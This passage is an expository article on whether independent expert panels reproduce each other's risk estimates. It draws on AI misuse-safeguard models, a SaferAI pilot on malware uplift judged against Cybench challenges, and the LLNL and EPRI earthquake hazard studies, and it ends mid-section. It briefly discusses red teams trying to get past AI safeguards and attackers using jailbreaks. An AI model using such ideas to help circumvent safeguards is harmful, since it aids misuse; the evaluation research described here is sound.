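# Reproducibility of Risk Estimates Across Independent Expert Panels

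## What it means to repeat an expert panel

Expert elicitation is a family of methods for turning specialists' judgement into numbers. Analysts use it, as Hanea, Hemming and Nane wrote in *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts* (2022), when data are absent or uninformative and somebody still has to make a critical decision. Some work in earthquake hazard, nuclear safety, medicine and conservation relies on it, and research on the risks of AI has recently started to use it.

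An expert panel is a group of experts who answer the same questions under a written procedure, called the elicitation protocol. The protocol also fixes how the analysts combine the answers into one estimate, a step known as aggregation. That estimate then goes into a risk model, much as a measurement would. People who rely on a measurement normally want to know whether a second laboratory would get the same result, and people who rely on a panel can likewise ask whether a different group of experts, working under the same protocol, would have produced a similar number. The answer depends on what counts as a repeat, and the term covers at least three different exercises.

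### Why risk models need numbers from experts

A risk model splits a bad outcome into pieces that someone can estimate. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, split the risk of deliberate misuse of an AI system into four: the number of people who might attempt an attack, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage if it does. Each of these numbers is a parameter. A model of AI safeguards could add one more, the probability $b$ that the safeguards block an attempt. For attacks that depend on the AI system, the expected yearly harm is then

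$$R = N \times a \times p \times (1-b) \times D$$

where $N$ is the number of attackers, $a$ the attempts per attacker, $p$ the chance of success with an unprotected system, and $D$ the damage.

Measuring $b$ requires a definition of an attempt. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) gives a usable one, in which a novice with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm by a particular route. The safeguards in the paper's example include training the assistant to refuse harmful requests, filtering inputs and outputs, checking identities and banning accounts. Clymer and colleagues would start with a red team, whose members try to get past the safeguards while the developer records how long it takes and how many harmful requests they get answered.

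That record of hours and requests is evidence about $b$, but $b$ is a probability about other people, so somebody has to judge how long a real attacker would persist. Clymer and colleagues therefore include surveyed judgements of threat-model experts among the inputs to their model, which uses time and effort rather than a single blocking probability. Even their test of account bans may rely on expert judgement, because some ways around a ban are illegal and a red team cannot try them.

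Experts have already supplied numbers close to this one. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesise influenza, and at 0.4% if anti-jailbreaking measures and mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders were also in place. The experts judged the two measures together, so nobody can extract $b$ from the answer, but it gives an idea of how much reassurance can depend on this sort of judgement.

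$b$ is also an awkward parameter because a small difference in it can mean a large difference in risk. If one panel estimates $b$ at 90% and another at 95%, the share of attempts that get through is 10% by the first estimate and 5% by the second, so the panels differ by a factor of two on the risk.

### From question to panel estimate

The IDEA protocol is a common way to run such a panel, and the one that Murray and colleagues use for AI risk. The letters stand for Investigate, Discuss, Estimate and Aggregate. Hemming, Burgman and colleagues (2017), in *A practical guide to structured expert elicitation using the IDEA protocol*, set out the detailed steps with conservation research in mind. Suppose an analyst recruits six experts to estimate $b$. (The numbers in this example are invented.)

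The analyst begins by giving the experts a briefing and a precise question, such as "Out of 100 misuse attempts next year that would have succeeded with the unprotected assistant, how many would the safeguards stop?" Two experts who agree on all the facts could still give different answers to a vaguer question like "How good are the safeguards?" The briefing defines an attempt, describes the safeguards and reports the red team's results. Murray and colleagues also give their experts base rates, incident reports and some simple calibration exercises, because people who know a field well may have little practice in expressing their judgments as probabilities.

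Each expert then privately gives the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies between the two bounds. The bounds come first so that the expert thinks about extremes before settling on a best guess. One expert might answer 70, 97 and 90, with 80% confidence. Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) chose this format in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* because earlier research had shown that it reduces overconfidence. Since experts pick their own confidence levels, the analyst rescales the intervals to a common level before comparing them.

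Suppose the six best guesses are 60, 75, 85, 90, 92 and 98. The experts see the spread, ideally without names attached, and discuss it with a facilitator. The expert at 60 counted an attempt as unblocked whenever the attacker got a single useful answer, while the others counted it only if the attacker got enough to carry on. Hanea, McBride and colleagues (2017), who tried the protocol on geopolitical forecasts, credit discussion with removing this sort of accidental disagreement over words. Some of the disagreement is real, though. The expert at 75 thinks attackers will buy working jailbreaks instead of looking for their own, and agreeing on definitions won't resolve that difference.

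The experts then make a second private estimate, giving 75, 80, 88, 90, 92 and 97. The analyst's last choice is whether to aggregate these with the mean, which is 87, or the median, which is 89. Even this choice moves the share of attempts that get through from 13% to 11%. Murray and colleagues keep more of the information than a single average would. In each run of their simulation, they draw one expert at random and use that expert's numbers throughout the model, so the result is a mixture of the experts' views.

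Experts in this procedure do not have to agree. Hemming and colleagues criticise the assumption that an elicitation should aim for consensus, and cite policies of the International Union for Conservation of Nature and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change that call for consensus. *Horizon Scan of Emerging Issues at the Intersection of National Security*, an IDEA study on AI and human enhancement, aimed only for a shared understanding of technical terms, and kept scores anonymous in both rounds so that group pressure would not distort them.

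Discussion still affects the estimates. *Reconciliation of expert priors for quantities and events* (2023) points out that the standard mathematical aggregation under IDEA assumes that experts judge independently, but six people who have spent an hour trying to persuade one another do not. If someone brings up a black market in jailbreaks, all six estimates of $b$ may drop together, and the within-panel spread (how far the members' estimates differ) will look normal. A panel that never discusses the black market might give a combined estimate ten points higher. Observing this between-panel spread (how far the panels' combined estimates differ) requires at least two panels.

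### Three tests that go by the name of repetition

| Test | What stays fixed | What changes | What a difference could reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same experts, same protocol | People, question, procedure | Time, memory, perhaps the evidence | Unstable individual judgement, or learning |
| New experts, same protocol | Question, briefing, procedure | People and the course of their discussion | Dependence on who was in the room |
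| New experts, different protocol | The quantity itself | People and procedure | Dependence on the people, the procedure or both |

Asking the same experts again is hard to do cleanly. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 forecasters about the chance of a very large human-caused disease outbreak in 2028, and 65 of them answered again three months later. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Twenty-six people lowered their forecast, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. Between the two surveys, they had learned that language models helped novices in a laboratory trial less than most of the forecasters had expected, and they had seen each other's forecasts. Some of the change presumably reflects this new information, but the survey cannot separate that from people giving different answers on different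 days. A shorter gap would have kept the evidence fixed, but the experts would have remembered their first answers.

A test with new experts under the same protocol comes closest to the second laboratory. It works best with parallel panels, which answer the same questions at about the same time, so that the evidence doesn't change either. Hemming and colleagues used this design in their study of the Great Barrier Reef. They randomly assigned 76 participants to eight groups, which all estimated the same 14 quantities. Random assignment matters because if an analyst drew one panel for $b$ from AI companies and another from universities, a gap between their estimates might reflect the recruiting more than chance variation between panels.

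A study of telescope proposals gives a rough idea of how closely repeated panels might agree. *Peer-review under review* (2018) modelled how independent panels would rank the same proposals at the European Southern Observatory. Two panels agreed on the top quarter of proposals about 55% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. The correlation between panels of six referees was 0.62, against 0.22 between single referees. Pooling judgments therefore made the rankings much more repeatable, but they still depended a good deal on which six referees reviewed the proposals. These figures don't carry over to IDEA panels, because ranking proposals is a different task from estimating a probability and the modelled rankings came before the referees had met to discuss the proposals.

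If both the experts and the protocol change, a difference between the panels' estimates is hard to interpret. Soares, Colson and colleagues compare five protocols in *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols for Healthcare Decision Making*. In *Developing a reference protocol for structured expert elicitation in health-care decision-making*, Bojke, Soares and colleagues (2021) found that existing guidelines were inconsistent on many points and that almost none of the recommended choices had empirical support. Two competent teams could therefore follow respectable guidance and still use different protocols.

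The aggregation rule is an easy place to see the effect. Under the classical method, experts also answer calibration questions, whose answers the analysts know or will learn, and those who do well count for more. Take the six final estimates of $b$ again, and suppose that the expert who said 97 does so well on the calibration questions as to earn half the total weight, with the rest shared equally. The weighted mean is 91, where the plain mean was 87. The share of attempts getting through falls from 13% to 9%, and no expert has changed their mind. (The classical method weights whole distributions, so this is a simplification.)

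Isolating the effect of procedure requires keeping the same experts. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) did this with three neurologists, who estimated five parameters of a clinical trial and answered ten calibration questions. Changing both the experts and the protocol is still useful, because if the estimates remain similar, that is better evidence of robustness than agreement under a shared protocol, which a quirk in the common briefing could explain.

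### Two panels can agree and both be wrong

Reproducibility is how closely different panels' estimates agree, while accuracy, as Hemming and colleagues define it, is the distance between a best estimate and the truth. Panels can agree and still be inaccurate. In the Forecasting Research Institute's study, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters (generalists with strong forecasting records) estimated when AI would match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. Both groups expected it to take until about 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had already done it by April 2025.

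A little algebra shows why a repeat can miss this. Write the estimates of two panels as

$$m_1 = b + s + e_1, \qquad m_2 = b + s + e_2$$

where $b$ is the true value, $s$ is an error that both panels share, perhaps because they read the same briefing or trained in the same field, and $e_1$ and $e_2$ are errors peculiar to each panel. The gap between the panels is $m_1 - m_2 = e_1 - e_2$. The shared error has cancelled out, and it could be any size.

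Disagreement between panels is more informative than agreement. If one panel puts $b$ at 90% and another at 60%, at least one of them is wrong by 15 points or more, whatever the true value. Repeating a panel can therefore reveal error but cannot rule it out, though panels in medicine and environmental science give some evidence of how often panels that agree are also accurate. There may be few other ways to check estimates of $b$. The reef forecasts could be compared with later outcomes and the virology test had a score, but attackers whom the safeguards stopped are unlikely to report it.

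### What a panel's range refers to

Panels report ranges as well as best estimates. A range of 70% to 97% describes the experts' uncertainty about the true value, not where the next panel's estimate would fall. Murray and colleagues say that their intervals reflect each expert's own uncertainty about the parameter. Hemming and colleagues likewise score intervals against the truth, so an expert who gives 80% intervals is well calibrated if they contain the true value on eight questions out of ten.

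In the notation above, an honest range for $b$ has to allow for $s + e_1$, while the next panel's distance from this one is $e_1 - e_2$, which can be a very different size. Experts who all think that the evidence on safeguards is poor might give a best guess of 85% with a range of 40% to 99%, and successive panels might each give answers within a few points of the last. The range is then far wider than the spread between panels, as it should be. The range can also be narrower than the difference between panels. Six colleagues who have worked on the same filters may settle on 93% to 97%, and a panel of fraud investigators may then say 80%.

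An analyst who wants a range that predicts other panels' estimates has to design the protocol for that purpose, by defining the relevant community of experts and asking for the spread of views within it. The SSHAC procedure for seismic hazard tries to do roughly this by representing the views of the wider technical community. Without such a step, the width of one panel's range is poor evidence of how much the next panel's estimate will differ.

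## How to measure the difference between two panels, with an AI malware example

*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) is a pilot study published in early 2025 by SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk assessment. Two groups of experts answered the same questions, from the same briefing, in the same two-hour workshop. The experts were split only to keep each discussion to a manageable size, yet the two groups' estimates were far apart. The paper prints each expert's answers, so readers can calculate how large the difference was, whether chance could explain it, and how much the result depends on how it is measured.

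### The pilot

In the scenario, a criminal group sends targeted phishing emails to an S&P 500 company, gets into its systems, installs malware, and steals data or money or collects a ransom. SaferAI's risk model divides this into six components, and the workshop covered one of them, the probability that the group successfully develops and deploys the malware. Professional forecasters in a separate study had estimated this probability at 25% for criminals without help from a language model. Starting from that baseline, the experts estimated how much the probability would rise if the criminals had a language model of a given ability. They had to assume that the criminals could already access the model's capabilities, for example through a jailbreak, so their estimates exclude the blocking probability $b$.

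To describe the model's ability, the researchers used Cybench, a benchmark of 40 "capture the flag" challenges, which are security puzzles with a hidden string to find. Cybench records how long the fastest human team took to solve each one. The experts saw five challenges, with solve times from 7 minutes to five and a half hours. For each, they estimated the criminals' chance of success if that were the hardest challenge the language model could solve.

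The experts had 15 minutes for each challenge. They spent half of that reading a description and entering a first estimate in a spreadsheet. They then looked at one another's estimates, discussed them with a moderator for five minutes, and had two and a half minutes to revise. This is a shortened version of the IDEA protocol, in which each expert gives a single probability without bounds.

The researchers invited 20 experts, of whom 11 accepted and nine took part. Two left after the first hour, and the other seven answered every question. The researchers dropped the answers of two who had misread what was asked, leaving five complete sets. They had split colleagues from the same organisation between the groups and included people from the public and private sectors in both. The assignment wasn't random, but it makes it hard to attribute the gap between the groups to one group sharing an employer.

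Group A reasoned that many criminal groups have limited technical skills, so a model that can solve hard technical problems would help them a lot. Its members also thought that the harder challenges came close to real malware development. Group B reasoned that the challenges are isolated puzzles that leave out the messy, interacting problems of real malware development. Its members therefore thought a model could solve every challenge and still add little, especially since few criminals know how to use a language model well.

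These are substantive positions, but some of the gap may come from the wording of the question. Participants asked how well the target company was defended, how good the criminals were at using language models, and how long they had. The question also didn't specify whether the model could solve the challenge reliably or had done so once, or how many attempts it took. The researchers noticed experts making slightly different assumptions. Several participants also felt pushed to raise their estimate each time because the challenges came in order of difficulty.

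Combining the two groups' estimates, Murray and colleagues concluded that the models of 2024, such as OpenAI's o1, would raise the chance of success from 25% to between 30% and 35%, and that a model able to solve all of Cybench would raise it to between 40% and 65%. Anthropic has since reported that its Claude Mythos Preview solved all 35 of the Cybench challenges it ran, on all ten attempts. The estimates for the hardest challenges, where the two groups disagreed most, are therefore the relevant ones for today's models.

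### What the raw estimates show

The table gives each group's mean estimate in per cent, before and after discussion, calculated from the individual answers.

| Challenge | Fastest human team | A, first | B, first | Gap, first | A, final | B, final | Gap, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. It Has Begun | 7 min | 30.0 | 41.8 | −11.8 | 28.3 | 27.0 | 1.3 |
| 2. Network Tools | 42 min | 43.0 | 27.4 | 15.6 | 41.5 | 27.7 | 13.8 |
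| 3. Unbreakable | 2 h 3 min | 40.0 | 30.0 | 10.0 | 39.0 | 30.0 | 9.0 |
| 4. Just Another Pickle Jail | 4 h 4 min | 51.7 | 33.5 | 18.2 | 58.3 | 33.0 | 25.3 |
| 5. Frog WAF | 5 h 30 min | 70.0 | 37.5 | 32.5 | 71.7 | 38.0 | 33.7 |

The average final gap is 16.6 percentage points. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) uses this figure as a yardstick for panels of simulated experts. The first two rows compare four experts with three, and the others compare three with two, because two people, probably the two who left early, have no entries after the second challenge. Excluding them from the first two rows as well changes the average gap only slightly, to 16.9 points.

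The average conceals that the two groups disagreed steadily more as the challenges got harder. On the easiest challenge, both stayed close to the 25% baseline they had been given. For a model that can solve the hardest, Frog WAF, Group A nearly tripled the baseline to 72%, while Group B raised it by half to 38%. If only one group had met, its figure would have been the paper's estimate. Group B's figure would have looked very firm, since both of its remaining members gave exactly 38%.

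Group B's answers are the best guesses of two people. Those guesses might be too high as easily as too low, and a third panel could have given lower ones. There is therefore little reason to treat them as a conservative lower bound on the uplift, although Murray and colleagues suggest they could serve as one.

The paper attributes the divergence to the groups' discussions, in which each group converged on its own rationale. The individual answers only partly support this. Discussion usually narrowed the spread within a group, and on the first three challenges it also brought the groups closer together. On the first, this was mainly because one member of Group B went from 75% to 30%. On Pickle Jail, the gap between the groups grew from 18 points to 25, as Group A's answers went from a range of 40–60% to 55–60% and Group B's went from 32–35% to 33% for both members. Most of that growth came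 from one person in Group A, who moved from 40% to 55%. On Frog WAF, the gap grew by about one point.

Most of the disagreement was therefore already present in the first estimates. The discussions may still have contributed to it, because everyone had discussed the first challenge before estimating the second. One member of Group B explained a first estimate on Frog WAF by saying that the discussion had shifted the focus from how hard the challenge was to whether it resembled a real network. Only the first estimates on the first challenge came before any discussion within the groups. The two people who remained in Group B to the end gave 25% and 25.5% there, lower than everyone in Group A. Group B may have happened to get two sceptics, but the pilot can't separate that from the effect of the group's discussions.

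Larger experiments show that discussion can increase disagreement between groups. *Deliberating About Dollars* (Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman, 2000) studied more than 500 mock juries, with over 3,000 members in total, who considered how severely to punish a defendant. When jurors gave their judgments on a rating scale, deliberation pushed high ratings up and low ratings down. When they gave them in dollars, the jury's award tended to be higher than its median member had wanted beforehand, and deliberation made the already erratic awards more erratic. A punitive award has no true value in the way that a probability of success does, so the size of the effect may not carry over to risk panels. But a protocol that reduces disagreement within each panel does not necessarily reduce it between panels.

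### Whether chance could explain the gap

Five experts with different opinions will rarely divide into two groups with the same average. A permutation test measures how unusual the observed gap is, given those five opinions. The analyst takes the experts' first answers, calculates the gap for every way of dividing them into a group of three and a group of two, and counts how many divisions give a gap at least as large as the observed one.

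There are ten such divisions. On Frog WAF, the real division gives the largest gap, so the p-value is one in ten, or 0.1. On Pickle Jail it is 0.2, because putting the two most worried experts together in the smaller group would have produced an even larger gap in the other direction. With groups of this size, the p-value can never be lower than 0.1, so it cannot reach the usual threshold of 0.05 however strongly the groups disagree.

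Seven experts answered the first two challenges, and there are 35 ways to divide them into panels of four and three. On Network Tools, two of those divisions give a gap at least as large as the observed one, so the p-value is 0.06. Asking more questions doesn't help much, since the same few people would answer them. Averaging each of the five remaining experts' first answers over all five challenges still leaves only ten ways to divide the experts, and the p-value is again 0.1. Adding people would help quickly, since there are 70 ways to divide eight experts into two panels of four.

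The test has to use first answers. Shuffling final answers would move someone from Group A to Group B with an answer they gave after hearing Group A's arguments, and nobody knows what they would have said after hearing Group B's. Even first answers are free of the group's influence only on the first challenge, for the reason given above. The pilot found a large gap between the groups, in the same direction on all five challenges after discussion, but it had too few people to rule out chance differences in who was assigned to each group.

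### Points, ratios and uplift

The gap has so far been given in percentage points, but other measures are often more useful. On Pickle Jail, Group A's final estimate of 58.3% is 1.8 times Group B's 33%. Measuring how much the language model adds requires subtracting the 25% baseline from both estimates. The uplift is then 33.3 points for Group A and 8 points for Group B, so Group A's estimate of the uplift is about four times Group B's.

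| Challenge | Gap in points | Ratio of probabilities | Ratio of uplifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. It Has Begun | 1.3 | 1.05 | 1.6 |
| 2. Network Tools | 13.8 | 1.5 | 6.2 |
| 3. Unbreakable | 9.0 | 1.3 | 2.8 |
| 4. Just Another Pickle Jail | 25.3 | 1.8 | 4.2 |
| 5. Frog WAF | 33.7 | 1.9 | 3.6 |

The groups disagreed most about Frog WAF when measured in points, but most about Network Tools when measured by uplift, because Group A saw a real benefit to the criminals there and Group B saw almost none.

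Which column matters depends on the decision. The risk model multiplies the probability of the malware step by the number of attacks, the damage per attack and the probabilities of the other steps. Someone, perhaps an insurer, may want to know the total harm from attacks of this kind. With everything else held fixed, that total would be 1.8 times as high using Group A's Pickle Jail estimate as using Group B's. Someone deciding whether to release the language model wants to know the extra harm it would cause, and the two groups' estimates of that differ by a factor of four.

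Ratios of uplifts become unstable when one of the uplifts is close to zero. On Network Tools, Group B's uplift was 2.7 points. If one of its three members had answered 25% instead of 28%, the uplift would have been 1.7 points and the ratio would have jumped from 6 to 10. If all three had stayed at the baseline, there would be no ratio to calculate. In such cases it is better to report both uplifts, so that readers can see that one is tiny.

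For safeguards the choice of scale matters even more, because the remaining harm depends on $1-b$, the share of attempts let through. Estimates of 90% and 99% for $b$ imply a tenfold difference in that share, while estimates of 45% and 54%, also nine points apart, imply a difference of only 1.2 times. An analyst comparing estimates of a high block rate should therefore compare $1-b$ rather than $b$.

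The log ratio is a convenient way to record such comparisons. If two panels estimate the same positive quantity as $x_1$ and $x_2$, it is

$$L = \ln\left(\frac{x_1}{x_2}\right).$$

The log ratio of two estimates is zero when the panels agree, and it has the same size whether the first estimate is double the second or half of it. It also suits models that multiply their parameters, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. If one panel's estimates are higher than another's by factors of 1.8, 2 and 3 on three parameters, the log ratios add up and the final risk differs by a factor of $1.8 \times 2 \times 3$, or nearly 11. If the differences point in opposite directions, they partly cancel. Comparing the parameters one at a time and ignoring the signs would not show whether the differences compound or cancel.

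Averaging the absolute values of the log ratios and converting the average back from a log gives a typical factor of disagreement. Across the five challenges, this factor is about 1.5 for the probabilities and 3.3 for the uplifts. Both correctly describe the same answers, so a claim that two panels agreed to within some factor means little unless the reader knows what they were estimating.

### Panel effects and individual effects

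The pilot's gap could have arisen because the groups had different members or because they had different discussions. A simple statistical model keeps these apart. Write the answer of expert $i$ in panel $j$ as

$$y_{ij} = \mu + P_j + I_{ij}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the true consensus, the average estimate that a great many panels would give under the same protocol. It could still be wrong, since it includes any error that all panels share. $P_j$ is the panel effect, which moves everyone in panel $j$ together. It might come from a persuasive argument or a shared reading of an ambiguous question. $I_{ij}$ is the individual effect, the expert's remaining difference from the rest of the panel.

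If these effects are independent of one another, with variances $\sigma_P^2$ for panels and $\sigma_I^2$ for individuals, the variance of the mean of a panel with $n$ members is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar{y}_j) = \sigma_P^2 + \frac{\sigma_I^2}{n}.$$

Only the second term depends on $n$. Each new member brings a new individual effect, and in a large panel the high and low effects tend to cancel. The panel effect is the same for every member, so averaging over more members doesn't change it. If Group B's view came from its argument about messy real-world conditions, adding ten more people who heard and accepted that argument would have produced a more precise version of the same low estimate.

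Suppose both standard deviations are 10 points (an invented figure). The mean of a five-member panel then has a standard deviation of 11 points around the true consensus. With 50 members it is 10.1, so 45 extra experts reduce it by less than one point. Averaging two separate panels of five reduces it to 7.7 with only ten experts. The gap between two such panels would have a standard deviation of about 15 points, so a gap like the pilot's average would not be unusual.

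The same problem arises in medical trials that assign whole clinics or villages, rather than individual patients, to a treatment. *Sample size calculations for cluster randomised controlled trials* (Hemming, Girling and colleagues, 2011) describes a planned trial of support for breastfeeding mothers that had 40 midwifery teams available and aimed to detect a rise in breastfeeding from 40% to 50%. If women under the same team were as alike as the higher of the previous estimates suggested, the trial could not reliably detect a rise smaller than about 12 percentage points, however many women each team enrolled.

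The standard measure of this likeness is the intraclass correlation, which for experts in panels is

$$\rho = \frac{\sigma_P^2}{\sigma_P^2 + \sigma_I^2}.$$

The intraclass correlation is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between panels. It ranges from zero, where answers from the same panel are no more alike than answers from different panels, to one, where everyone in a panel gives the same answer and only the panels differ. In the invented example it is 0.5.

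The intraclass correlation also shows how many independent opinions a panel is worth, in the sense of opinions from people who each sat on a different panel:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}.$$

With $\rho = 0.5$, a panel of five is worth 1.7 independent experts, and a panel of any size is worth less than two. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, analysed combining sources with correlated errors in general, and found that the upper limits on precision tend to be "remarkably low". Weak correlations matter too if the groups are large. In an example from *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*, a trial with classes of 20 and an intraclass correlation of 0.05 needs almost twice as many students as it would if they were independent.

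The value of $\rho$ calculated from the pilot depends heavily on which answers are used. A standard analysis of variance for Pickle Jail gives 0.65 from the first answers and 0.98 from the final ones. The first figure has a 95% confidence interval that runs from zero to almost one. The second is less meaningful than it looks, because discussion brings the answers within a group closer together, which raises $\rho$ even if the group's mean does not change. If members converge on the average of their first answers, the panel's estimate is exactly as repeatable as it was before the discussion. A larger panel would also make that average more stable, which breaks the assumption that $\sigma_P^2$ does not depend on $n$.

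A better approach is to estimate the gap that individual differences alone would produce. In the first answers on Pickle Jail, estimates within the same group had a standard deviation of about 9 points. With that much variation, splitting people into a group of three and a group of two would typically produce a gap of around 8 points, but the final gap was 25. Taken at face value, the excess implies a panel effect with a standard deviation of about 17 points. However, two panels provide only one gap, so the true figure could be far from 17. A usable estimate of $\sigma_P^2$ requires more panels.

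Analysts can still let experts talk to each other. *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates* (2017) reports an experiment in which 5,180 people at a public event answered general knowledge questions, first alone and then in groups of five that had to agree on an answer. The average of as few as four group answers was more accurate than the average of thousands of individual ones. The questions had known answers, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. Because the groups were separate, their errors could cancel out. A single panel has the benefit of discussion, but there are no other panels' errors to offset its own.

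### Agreement over a whole set of questions

A risk model usually needs many parameters, and an analyst may want one number for how well two panels agree on all of them. The ordinary correlation coefficient is a poor choice. Over the five challenges, the two groups' final means have a nearly perfect correlation of 0.96 because both groups raised their estimates as the challenges got harder. The correlation doesn't reflect that Group A raised its estimates about four times as fast as the other group.

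A second kind of intraclass correlation does take account of it. *Robust Permutation Test of Intraclass Correlation Coefficient for Assessing Agreement* sets out the usual model, in which a rating is the sum of an overall mean, an effect of the thing rated, an effect of the rater and a residual. With questions as the things rated and panels as the raters, the agreement between panels is

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma_Q^2}{\sigma_Q^2 + \sigma_R^2 + \sigma_E^2},$$

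where $\sigma_Q^2$ is the variance between questions, $\sigma_R^2$ the variance due to some panels giving higher answers than others in general, and $\sigma_E^2$ whatever is left. For the pilot's final means this comes to about 0.27. A high value is good news here, since it means that the answers depend on the question much more than on the panel. For $\rho$, which compares experts answering one question, a high value is bad news. Reports that give "the intraclass correlation" without saying what it compares are easy to misread.

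This measure also depends on which questions the analyst chose. *Estimation of an inter-rater intra-class correlation coefficient that overcomes common assumption violations* points out that the intraclass correlation goes up when the things rated are more varied than they would be in real use. Adding a few questions with answers everyone knows to be near 0% or 100% would raise the pilot's 0.27 considerably without bringing the two groups any closer on the malware questions that matter.

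When panels report ranges, the analyst can also measure how much they overlap, for instance by dividing the length they share by the total length they cover. Ranges of 60–90% and 80–95% share 10 points out of 35, an overlap of 0.29. The pilot did not collect such ranges, but the spread of its final answers shows how the measure can mislead. On the first challenge, Group A's answers ran from 28% to 29% and Group B's from 25.5% to 30%, an overlap of only 0.22 even though the group means are about one point apart. Two panels that both answered "between 5% and 95%" would have an overlap of 1, the maximum. Overlap is therefore only useful alongside the widths of the ranges and the gap between the best estimates. As under IDEA, the analyst must first rescale the ranges to a common confidence level.

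## Seismic hazard studies that covered the same sites

Earthquake engineering has a much larger comparison than the malware pilot, which compared two groups of a few people each in a single workshop. In the 1980s, two organisations separately estimated the earthquake hazard at nuclear power plants in the eastern United States, each with its own experts and procedure. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (LLNL) covered 69 plant sites for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses the plants. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) covered 56 of them for a group of utilities. The two studies roughly agreed about which sites were the most hazardous, but their mean estimates for the same site were often far apart. Efforts to explain the differences led to a new and very elaborate protocol for expert panels.

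### How to read a hazard curve

A seismic hazard curve gives the probability, for one site and one year, that the ground will shake harder than each of a range of levels. The usual measure of shaking is peak ground acceleration, in centimetres per second squared or as a fraction of $g$, the acceleration of gravity (about 981 cm/s²). To calculate the curve, an analyst needs to know how often earthquakes of each size occur at each distance from the site, and how hard each of them would shake the ground there. In simplified form,

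$$H(x) = \sum_k \nu_k \, P(A > x \mid m_k, r_k)$$

where $\nu_k$ is the yearly number of earthquakes of magnitude $m_k$ at distance $r_k$, and $P(A > x \mid m_k, r_k)$ is the chance that such an earthquake produces an acceleration above $x$. Strictly speaking this is a yearly frequency, but for rare events the frequency and the probability are almost equal.

Large earthquakes are so uncommon east of the Rocky Mountains that both inputs depend heavily on expert judgement. Different experts' inputs lead to different curves, so the analyst reports the mean and some percentiles of the curves at each level of shaking. The table gives LLNL's 1993 results for the Arkansas plant, in chances in a million per year, from Sobel's *Revised Livermore Seismic Hazard Estimates for Sixty-Nine Nuclear Power Plant Sites* (1994).

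| Acceleration exceeded | 15th percentile | Median | Mean | 85th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 cm/s² (0.05 g) | 78 | 540 | 1,273 | 2,010 |
| 150 cm/s² (0.15 g) | 6.0 | 56 | 202 | 304 |
| 250 cm/s² (0.25 g) | 1.4 | 17 | 73 | 114 |
| 500 cm/s² (0.5 g) | 0.11 | 2.3 | 14 | 20 |
| 1,000 cm/s² (1 g) | 0.003 | 0.17 | 1.7 | 2.1 |

The mean is about twice the median for weak shaking and ten times the median for very strong shaking, because the estimates for strong shaking differ by orders of magnitude and the largest ones mostly determine the arithmetic mean.

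A hypothetical example shows how much one expert can change a panel's mean. Suppose five experts estimate the yearly probability of exceeding 0.2 g at 10, 20, 30, 40 and 1,000 in a million. The median is 30, but the mean is 220, more than five times the second-highest estimate. Without the fifth expert, the mean and median are both 25. An extremely low estimate barely changes the mean. If the lowest estimate were 0.01 instead of 10, the mean of all five would still be 218.

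If each of the five experts is equally likely to be right, the mean of 220 in a million is still the correct overall probability, and a risk model should multiply it by the damage. But it is hard to decide whether to give the fifth expert a one-in-five chance of being right.

The choice between median and mean can change which of two plants has the higher estimated hazard. For shaking above 1 g, LLNL's median is higher for Bellefonte than for Arkansas (0.29 against 0.17 in a million), but its mean is lower for Bellefonte (1.5 against 1.7 in a million).

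### The LLNL and EPRI studies

An earthquake badly damaged Charleston, South Carolina, in 1886. In 1982 the US Geological Survey advised the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to assess the likelihood of large earthquakes along the eastern seaboard, including at places with no record of one. The Commission sponsored the LLNL study partly for this reason, and recommended that the industry carry out an independent study so that the Commission could compare the results.

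The two studies were similar in outline but differed in many of their steps.

| | LLNL | EPRI |
|---|---|---|
| Where earthquakes occur, and how often | 11 experts, questioned individually | Six teams of geoscientists |
| How hard the ground shakes | Five experts, each supplying several models | Three models that the analysts selected and weighted after a workshop |
| Combination | Every pairing of an earthquake-source expert with a ground-motion expert | Each team's sources with the weighted ground-motion models |
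| Local soil conditions | Corrected for | Not corrected for |

The studies also used different cut-offs for the smallest earthquake they counted. The comparison therefore involved new experts and a different protocol, so it was not a clean replication. The gap between the results could come from the experts, the procedure or the technical choices that the analysts made for them.

In a later review, the National Research Council wrote that the studies ranked the sites in about the same order by mean hazard, but that the means differed greatly and LLNL's were consistently higher. Agreement on the order would be enough for a regulator choosing which plants to inspect first, but deciding whether to strengthen a plant, or whether earthquakes pose a greater risk there than floods, requires the absolute numbers.

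Cornell's *An Interim Recommendation for DOE Use of the LLNL and EPRI Hazard* (1991) compared the LLNL and EPRI results at some 70 sites and found that the medians were quite similar but the stated uncertainty around them was quite different. The National Research Council saw less agreement between the medians. At two of the three widely separated sites it plotted, LLNL's median was well above EPRI's.

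Figures from the US Department of Energy show how both descriptions can be fair. The department, which had its own nuclear facilities to protect, compared the two studies at 0.2 g in its *Guidelines for Use of Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Curves* (1992). For each site, it divided LLNL's median hazard by EPRI's. The table summarises those ratios with and without Expert 5, one of LLNL's ground-motion experts.

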